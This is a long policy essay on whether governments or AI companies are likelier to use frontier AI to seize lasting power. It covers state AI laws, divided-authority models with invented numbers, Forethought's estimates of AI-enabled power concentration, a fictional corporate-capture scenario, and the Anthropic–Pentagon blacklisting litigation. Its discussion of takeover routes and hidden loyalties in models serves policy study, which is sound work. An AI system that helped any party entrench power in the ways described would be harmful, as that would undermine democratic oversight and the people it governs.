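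The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI legislation, as The Dispatch recounts. On 11 December 2025 the president issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a draft federal law to override them, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The administration said that fifty different regimes would burden companies, especially start-ups, and weaken the United States in its competition with other countries.

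The federal government cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. It needs a court to strike the statute down or Congress to override it. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition, as Levi and colleagues note, and California passed its audit laws two months later. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's safety risks, according to his office. Newsom was more conciliatory when he signed the bill, calling for sustained action from "every level of government", according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

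As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden any of the three states' frontier AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would restrict state laws, but its two sponsors still disagree about how much. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both houses pass it first.

Illinois has already planned for a federal law. Under the engrossed text, a developer may comply with the state's rules by meeting equivalent federal ones, but if it then breaks the federal rules, it also violates Illinois law. A federal agency that enforced its rules leniently for a favoured company could not, on its own, protect that company from the Illinois attorney general. Congress could end this safeguard by overriding the Illinois law. It could also write a single national rulebook and let state attorneys general enforce it, as it has done for children's online privacy. That would give developers the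 uniform rules the administration wants for them without giving the president sole control over enforcement.

### One withdrawal order under three systems

Suppose a regulator orders a popular AI model off the market because it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The claim may be true, and a university laboratory may have found a way round the model's filters. It could also be a pretext. The model might pass a test for biological weapons risk, but journalists have been using it to search leaked records that embarrass the head of government, and an election is five weeks away.

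Suppose a single licensing agency can revoke an AI developer's licence in an afternoon, shortly before an election. If the developer's model is dangerous, the agency can prevent a great deal of harm. But it can act just as fast on a pretext, and the public would see the same announcement. The developer may win in court, but a ruling that takes six weeks will come after the election. The agency may also leave a dangerous model on sale because the company's founder is a friend of the minister, an error the public is less likely to notice.

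Under company self-regulation, officials can only ask a company to withdraw a model. The company can refuse a request made on a pretext, at least if the officials have no other way to hurt the company. When the danger is real, the safety staff may persuade the chief executive to withdraw the model the same day. They may also lose the argument, because withdrawal costs $15 million a day and the laboratory's method is open to dispute. If they lose, nobody outside the company can overrule the decision.

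**Under divided authority**, the result depends on how the rules work together. Suppose the regulator may suspend a model on its own for five days, while an auditor chosen by lot repeats the published test. A judge may extend the suspension only if the auditor confirms the danger, and a legislative committee that includes opposition members receives the file. The dangerous model goes offline on Monday and stays offline. In the pretext case, the model passes the auditor's test, the order lapses on Saturday, and officials have a false claim on the record. The journalists still lose five days. Under the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders, they could lose the rest of the campaign unless the expedited hearing came soon enough.

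Divided authority can also fail when the danger is real. If no published test covers a new danger, the auditor cannot confirm it and the model returns to the market.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the agency, the auditor and the judge decide independently, and each would support an order 90% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is a pretext.

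| Who must support a lasting order | Chance of stopping a real danger | Chance that a pretext succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 90% | 20% |
| Agency and auditor | 81% | 4% |
| Agency, auditor and judge | 73% | 0.8% |
| Either agency or auditor | 99% | 36% |

If each of *n* bodies independently supports a justified order with probability *a* and a pretext with probability *b*, the probabilities that all of them agree are *aⁿ* and *bⁿ*. Since *b* is much smaller than *a*, each additional approval required reduces abuse by a much larger proportion than it reduces protection. But if *a* is 0.9, for example, requiring three approvals would return more than a quarter of the dangerous systems to the market. That may be too great a risk to accept to prevent a few weeks of censorship if a missed danger could kill thousands of people. The extra approvals look much better when the danger is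 only moderate and the censorship could decide an election. A legislature could therefore require fewer approvals for orders addressing biological risks than for those addressing harms that society can repair.

### Delay, fees and the approval of auditors

A short provisional order addresses much of the complaint that divided authority is slow, because the regulator can act first and the other bodies can review the decision afterwards. The developer can still withdraw the model sooner. Lawmakers would have to forbid repeated orders on the same evidence, or an official could extend a five-day suspension indefinitely. Delay can also occur before any order, because each body may assume that another is handling the problem. Giving one named official the duty to open a case would help.

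Auditors' pay is harder to fix. SB 813 lets an auditor charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fees do not depend on the result. The engrossed Illinois text has a similar rule and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favourable finding, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. With so few frontier developers, losing one client could cost an auditor a large share of its income. In The Dispatch, Leicht compares such auditors to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to highly risky loans before the 2008 crisis and came under close scrutiny only after the crash.

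Illinois already has part of a solution, since its emergency management agency may charge large developers proportionate fees to cover the cost of administering the law. A state could pay auditors from a similar common fund and assign them at random, as Anthropic suggests, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a particular company. But auditors would then depend on the state, which would run the fund and keep the list of auditors.

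That dependence gives a government a way to control the auditors. SB 813 requires the agency's procedures for suspending an auditor to take account of conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that reasonably calls into question the auditor's "integrity, objectivity, or competence". Officials need some ground like the last one to remove bad auditors. But the agency belongs to the governor's administration, and a vindictive official could use the same ground against an auditor that had cleared a disfavoured company's model.

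Suppose the auditor in the numerical example copies the agency's decision half the time because it fears losing the agency's approval. The chance that a pretext gets past both then rises from 4% to 12%. Fixed terms, written reasons for any suspension and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that fear. States could also recognise one another's auditors, so that an auditor that lost California's approval could still work in Illinois.

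These safeguards need at least one body that the government does not control. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among the people, the state, enterprises and AI systems, which they treat as a fourth centre of power. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies because it depends on institutions that can distribute power. If the agency, the auditor and the judge all follow the same leader, requiring all three to approve a government action is no more likely to stop one taken on a pretext than requiring approval from one of them.

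## Whether a government or a company is likelier to seize lasting power

The four positions start to diverge on whether company leaders or heads of government are the greater danger. People who worry most about company leaders tend to want a strong regulator to restrain them, while those more worried about heads of government would rather not give them control of one. Supporters of divided authority often refuse to rank the two dangers. In a CBS interview in September 2026, Amodei said he was concerned that one government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could", according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He preferred some form of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Obsolete replies that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all.

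History offers some evidence about whether a government or a company is likelier to seize lasting power, but it comes from a time when rulers and companies both needed many people to work for them.

### How democracies have ended

The political scientist Milan Svolik divided democratic breakdowns in his data into military coups and incumbent takeovers, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on the office and stays in power. Incumbent takeovers have outnumbered coups since the end of the Cold War, and by the 2000s they made up about four in five breakdowns. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), Svolik found that new democracies that survive long enough become much safer from coups, but he found no similar drop in the risk of incumbent takeover.

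An incumbent trying to entrench power mostly needs legal powers, such as appointing judges, licensing broadcasters and auditing charities, rather than the troops a coup requires. Authority over AI developers would be another such power. Svolik's result is also a reason not to trust a regulator with wide discretion just because the country has long been a democracy.

But a risk that doesn't fall with age can still be small. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours problem profile, Hadshar notes that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship and that mature ones almost never suffer coups.

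*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. The report is from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that has thousands of scholars rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Of those 44 governments, 32 censor the media, the most common tactic, and 30 repress civil society. The 44 include the United States, the United Kingdom and seven members of the European Union, so the trend has reached the places where most frontier AI regulation is being written.

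These figures show which way countries are moving, so a country on the list may still be a democracy. Declines can also be reversed. Nord and colleagues class ten of the 18 countries that were improving as "U-turns", meaning they were recovering from an earlier decline. The record therefore shows that elected leaders often try to entrench themselves, but it is much weaker evidence that they succeed permanently. The fear is that AI would make recoveries rarer.

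### The disputed case of the United States

V-Dem's main index combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. On this measure, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and fell to its 1965 level. The score for legislative constraints on the president dropped by a third in one year, to its lowest in more than a century. Election scores stayed stable, "for now", so V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* points out.

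Part of the dispute is about how to measure democracy. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that expert ratings might partly reflect the experts' growing pessimism, since more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little sign of such a bias and that these indicators miss subtler damage. The exchange predates the 2025 scores, so it bears on V-Dem's method more than on its rating of the United States.

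The Trump administration and V-Dem disagree about what democracy requires. A February 2025 executive order on independent agencies argued that they were less accountable to the American people because they had escaped proper supervision by the president. On this view, a president who takes control of the agencies is carrying out voters' wishes. V-Dem counts checks on the executive as part of liberal democracy, so it scores the same change as a loss. The two sides could therefore classify the country differently even if they agreed on nearly every fact about who controls which agency.

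The elections of November 2026 give the sceptics some support. The president's opponents won both houses of Congress, which shows that he can still be opposed. But V-Dem's finding was about checks between elections, and many of the proposed limits on an AI regulator are checks of that kind. For example, the FRONTIER Act would send every suspension order to Congress, but this would restrain the Secretary of Commerce only if Congress were willing to object.

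### Companies that governed

It is hard to name a company that has taken over the government of its own country, but some have ruled other countries. The best-known is Britain's East India Company. Mukunda calls it the first company that was also a sovereign, according to *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian account of his Bloomberg column on AI companies' struggle for governments' power. The company minted coins, ran courts and commanded an army of about 260,000 soldiers, who swore loyalty to it. That army was roughly twice the size of Britain's. The company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and raised them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people.

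The British government could have ended the East India Company's rule in India much sooner. But in the 1770s, according to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held shares in the company or took payments from it. The state took over the company's lands and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, more than 90 years after the company began taxing Bengal.

The British East India Company governed millions of people for about a century while its overseers profited, which supports those who fear companies more. But people who fear governments more can answer that it owed its monopoly to a royal charter, never ruled Britain, and lost everything once Parliament decided to act. The Dutch East India Company also got its right to wage war and sign treaties from a state, which took over its possessions when it failed. Both companies, the largest corporate powers in history,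 grew out of privileges granted by governments.

A government strong enough to break up a dangerous company may take over the company's power instead of ending it. When the British state removed the East India Company from power in India, it kept the empire and ruled Indians without their consent, as the company had.

Today's AI companies have no armies, although Mukunda suggests that drones may make a quarter of a million soldiers unnecessary. The companies do have money to spend on politics. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent over $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Some of that spending cancelled out because the billionaires backed different candidates, but it would not if the companies wanted the same thing.

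### Forethought's estimates

On 26 November 2026, Forethought, the research group behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, published one author's estimates of these dangers. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

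The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the estimate contributes 11.5 percentage points to an unconditional forecast. That forecast would also include the chance that a condition fails and power becomes concentrated anyway.

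The method combines judgement with a simple model. The model's inputs are more detailed guesses, so it keeps the author's guesses consistent with one another but adds no independent evidence. nonplus describes the ranges as wide. The ranking of the routes probably deserves more weight than the figures, since an author can get every probability wrong and still rank them correctly.

The two largest routes to lasting power are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of government of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. In the second, the company supplies capabilities that the government lacks, and the government supplies legal authority and protection from interference. Because each partner needs the other, this route is hard to classify as a seizure of power by either the state or a company. A policy that gave officials more power and made companies friendlier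 to them could reduce the danger from a rebellious company while increasing the danger from an alliance.

nonplus gives company leaders acting alone a lower figure mainly because their own government could notice a company's growing power and step in. That is a sensible reason, and the East India Company's fate partly supports it. But it means that the 8% already takes some government power for granted. If officials could not inspect a developer or block it, the estimate for company leaders would have to rise. Someone who cites the 8% as a reason to strip governments of those powers would be removing part of what keeps it at 8%.

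### Company leaders and gradual economic change

Hadshar describes three processes that could concentrate power: AI-enabled seizures of institutions, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand events and organise. She reports that the experts she and her colleagues consulted disagree about which matters most. She worries most about them combining, because wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to control information.

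She illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the government places all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Three years later, the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if he blocks the merger, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives of the two merging companies get nearly every decision they want without having broken any law mentioned in the story.

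The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about likelihood, but it does show how a forecaster could miss a corporate takeover by looking for a fight between a company and its government. The Apex executives don't have to overcome the state, because the state puts them on the council. A government that concentrated AI development in order to control it would have built the institution the executives used.

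Hadshar argues that economic changes could shift power to AI companies without anyone plotting to seize it. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Officials might then attend mainly to the companies, even if elections continued. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi published, Hadshar says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that they may not work for AI workforces that act much faster.

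Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, starts from the same loss of dependence but worries about a stronger state. Ball, who now leads a team at OpenAI, was giving his own views. He warns that besides automated forces, rulers could have revenue from data centres, and so no longer need people who are willing to pay taxes. The more likely outcome would depend on whether the government can command and tax the data centres or their owners can bargain with it as equals, and regulation directly affects that balance.

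One company could also outgrow everyone else. Hadshar notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's output. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose one reached 1% and then grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would need about 20 years to match the rest of the world combined. If it tripled every year, it would need a little over four. A legislature has time to respond to the slower company with competition law or taxes, but might well be too late for the faster one. People who expect AI progress to accelerate sharply therefore have more reason to fear company leaders than the historical record suggests.

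On the whole, the evidence suggests that a head of government is more likely than a company leader to seize lasting power. Sitting leaders have done it, or come close, many times, and they already command the police and the army. The main doubt is whether the past is a good guide, since no company has ever had an AI workforce.

### What regulation would change

Even if governments are more likely than companies to seize lasting power, it does not follow that they should have less power over AI. The case for or against a regulatory power depends on how much that power changes each risk. Similarly, a driver who is more likely to die in a crash than in a fire has no reason to refuse a fire extinguisher unless carrying it makes crashes more likely.

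Let Δ*p* be the fall in the probability of a catastrophe that results from regulation, and *D* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let Δ*q* be the rise in the probability that someone entrenches themselves in power, and *E* the loss if they do. Leaving aside ordinary costs such as paperwork and delayed products, regulation is favoured if

Δ*p* × *D* > Δ*q* × *E*

This inequality includes only the changes in the risks of catastrophe and entrenchment, not the total risks. Regulation may raise by *g* the chance that a government entrenches itself and lower by *c* the chance that a company does, so Δ*q* = *g* − *c*. If *c* is larger than *g*, regulation reduces the risks of both catastrophe and entrenchment, and there is no trade-off between them.

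The rise in the government's share is *g* = *a* × *s*, where *a* is the chance that a government willing to entrench itself holds office while the regulatory power exists, and *s* is how much the power raises that government's chance of success.

The numbers in this example are invented. A country is considering a licensing agency that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%. There is a 20% chance that a government willing to abuse the agency will come to office. Because the courts are independent, the agency would raise that government's chance of entrenching itself by only 4 percentage points, so *g*, the added risk of government entrenchment, is 20% of 4, or 0.8 points. The agency also lowers the risk of a corporate takeover by 0.3 points, so the total risk of entrenchment rises by 0.5 points. If catastrophe and entrenchment are equally bad, at 100 units of loss each, licensing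 lowers the expected loss from catastrophe by 1 unit and raises the expected loss from entrenchment by 0.5, and the country should adopt it.

If weak courts mean that having the agency improves an abusive government's chance of success by 9 points instead of 4, then *g* is 1.8 points and the net rise is 1.5. Licensing then loses 1.5 units to save 1, so the country should reject it. With the other numbers unchanged, the country should reject licensing whenever the agency improves an abusive government's chances by more than 6.5 points.

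A milder regulatory power can pass the test even where licensing fails it. Suppose that in the same country with weak courts, a disclosure law would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 0.3 points and the risk of a corporate takeover by 0.1 points, but would raise an abusive government's chance of seizing lasting power by just 1 point.

| Rule | Fall in catastrophe risk | Net rise in entrenchment risk | Result |
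|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, independent courts | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | Adopt |
| Licensing, weak courts | 1.0 points | 1.5 points | Reject |
| Disclosure, weak courts | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | Adopt |

Whether governments or companies were the larger threat to begin with made no difference in any of these cases. If the background risk of government entrenchment were 20% instead of 10%, every row would stay the same, unless the higher figure also meant that an abusive government was more likely to take office or that the agency would help it more. That link is quite plausible, so evidence about background risk is still useful, but it can count against a rule only if it changes *a* or *s*.

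Lasting tyranny and an AI catastrophe may also not be equally bad. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. If lasting tyranny is 1,000 times worse than an accident of that size, even a power certain to prevent one such accident would be worth having only if it raised the risk of entrenchment by less than 0.1 percentage points. Many people would consider a catastrophe that killed most of humanity worse than tyranny, because a tyranny leaves survivors who might one day overthrow it. Hadshar argues, however, that rulers with an advantage in AI could use it to secure their regime, which would make an overthrow less likely. A power to stop models that threaten a pandemic is therefore easier to justify than the same power over smaller harms.

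Another reason Forethought's estimates are hard to fit into the inequality is that Forethought assumes the alignment problem is solved. This excludes the loss of human control over AI, one of the main catastrophes that regulation is meant to prevent, and so removes much of the left-hand side. The estimates cover part of the right-hand side under that assumption, so the 23% is not directly comparable with a separate estimate of catastrophe risk that doesn't share it.

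The estimates are more useful as a list of routes to check a particular rule against. A licensing agency would probably lower the risk from company leaders acting alone, because officials could see what they were doing and stop them. It might raise the risk of an alliance between a president and a favoured company by letting the president hold back that company's rivals. If it slowed developers in democracies, it could also help an autocracy overtake them. A requirement to protect models from theft would make it harder for the autocracy to overtake them, and would give a president little leverage at home. An independent search for hidden loyalties in models used by the government would hinder both a company leader trying to seize power and an ally in office.

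Svolik's and V-Dem's data help estimate *a*, the chance that a government willing to entrench itself comes to office, which appears too high to ignore even in old democracies. The data are much less useful for estimating *s*, because no government has yet tried to stay in office by using a licensing power over frontier AI. The closest evidence on *s* is how officials have used their existing powers over AI companies and what entrenched governments have done with regulators in other industries.

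## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

Between July 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration cut off Anthropic's military business, restricted foreign access to two of the company's models, required the AI that agencies buy to be politically neutral, and created new bodies to coordinate its dealings with developers. None of these acts relied on a statute written for frontier AI, but they are still the best indication of how officials might use such a statute. They show which powers officials used when a company refused their demands, and how much the courts let stand.

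### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. A contract for classified work signed that June restricted how the military could use them. Dean Ball, who served in the administration but had no part in the negotiations, told Persuasion that the Pentagon kept basically the same restrictions when it expanded the deal in July 2025. A dispute later arose over two of them, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and kills people with no human involvement.

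These limits were only promises in a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down Claude after the military installed it. At first, officials did not treat the limits as a security problem. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

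In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

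Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

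Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, but cited no statute in the post. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies with no military role, including the Treasury, the health department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, had stopped using Claude.

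### The case against a supplier's veto

The government mainly argued that Anthropic should not decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and said those decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves the military bound by any limits Congress has enacted. On this view, a company that wants tighter limits on surveillance should ask Congress for them.

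Officials also had practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

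Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, his statement on the California ruling, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to the uncertainty when the military depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

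These are good reasons for the Pentagon to hire another company, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. They are weaker reasons to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or to bar a defence contractor from using it in a civilian business.

### Two statutes, two courts

On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue both there and in California, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

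| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
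| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Congress passed the defence procurement law because it feared attacks on military computer systems, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. In it, Michael warned of hidden back doors and of changes to Claude in the middle of a war. By the August ruling, the government had retreated from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

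The remaining reason was the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which the memorandum attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin contrasted this with an email about new contract language that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here." She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids, and that they should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before they acted. The government plans to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

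The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority then upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

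Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority held that the 2018 act concerns what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

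The majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found no causal connection between them and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Two federal courts have now disagreed, on much the same events, about whether officials were punishing a critic.

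Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that permits a blacklist under the act, according to a news report on Formosa Deportiva's site. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

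If the majority is right about the word "manipulate", the act applies well beyond Anthropic. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff to a war zone without protection. The problem is worse in AI because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description could apply to any competitor's model, so a government that relied on this reasoning could choose which developer to exclude.

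Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later, complaining of "conclusion first and justification later". On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

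Such requests usually fail. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company with doubts about doing business with it. Lin issued a temporary order 27 days after the first posts, which is fast for a court, but by then one partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator.

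### The June order and the export letter

The executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers choose whether to show the government their most capable models before release. That month, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models through an "is informed" letter, a private, binding notice under export law.

Export controls are usually meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. They were designed for goods that cross a border, but Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, and this mismatch led to the lawsuit over the meaning of "export". To obey a restriction on foreign users, a company needs to know who and where its users are, so the restriction can burden domestic customers too.

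The letter was subject to fewer safeguards than the Pentagon's designations. The procurement law that Lin applied requires the defence secretary to consult other officials, find in writing that no milder measure would be enough, and notify Congress. Hegseth skipped or rushed some of these steps, and Lin could check his actions against the law's requirements. She could also quote Michael's memorandum because the government had to give her its administrative record. A court has far less to examine when the measure is an unpublished letter that is largely exempt from judicial review.

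The letter also makes the executive order look less voluntary. A developer deciding whether to show the government its next model knows that the government can restrict that model's customers by private letter. If the developer shared the model, an outsider could not easily tell whether it wanted expert help with testing or feared the consequences of declining.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

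The administration had already used its purchasing power to influence what AI models produce. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

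The order gave accuracy as its reason. It cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. It stated that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but had a duty not to buy models that sacrifice truth to an ideological agenda.

The order has mostly led to more paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the developer built and tested the model. A supplier can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for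 removing the model.

Developers kept selling to the government after the order. Weeks later, in August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches. The order does not apply to models sold to the public, and a company can build a separate version for the government, as Anthropic had done for national security customers. But a developer might find it cheaper to change the model that everyone uses.

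The order's weakness is that "neutral" is vague. Two officials could read the same answer about immigration and disagree about whether it is partisan. This matters little while agencies only ask for documents, but an official who wanted to end a contract for another reason could look for biased answers, and almost any model will produce a few. Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, although neither he nor Hegseth based the ban on the 2025 order.

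### The Super Intelligence Force, the prosecutors and the FTC

In autumn 2026 the administration began to centralise its handling of AI. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, the week after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Six companies had signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls in the same week as the meeting.

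Clayton's main job is to oversee the country's intelligence agencies. That gives him ready access to people who understand foreign espionage and cyberattacks, two of the government's chief worries about AI. He also coordinates policy towards AI developers, whose models those agencies want to use. A developer that refuses to let the agencies use its models for some purpose may therefore have to deal with him on other matters.

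The Justice Department's task force, announced on 5 November, is the Force's main contact in the department. The National Law Review (2026) reports that its co-chairs are the attorney general's designees, the associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general, and that its members include representatives of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the National Security Division. The task force is to recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures. It also absorbs a team set up in January to challenge US states' AI laws, and will advise on legislation that promotes advanced AI "without burdensome regulation".

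Prosecutors do not appear to need the task force's approval in AI cases, but they must notify it on request, so a company's lawyers can approach the task force as well as the local prosecutor. They could do this to correct a prosecutor's misunderstanding of the technology. They could also ask senior appointees for leniency, and those appointees could ask for something in return. The memorandum makes this possible, but there is no public evidence so far that anyone has done it.

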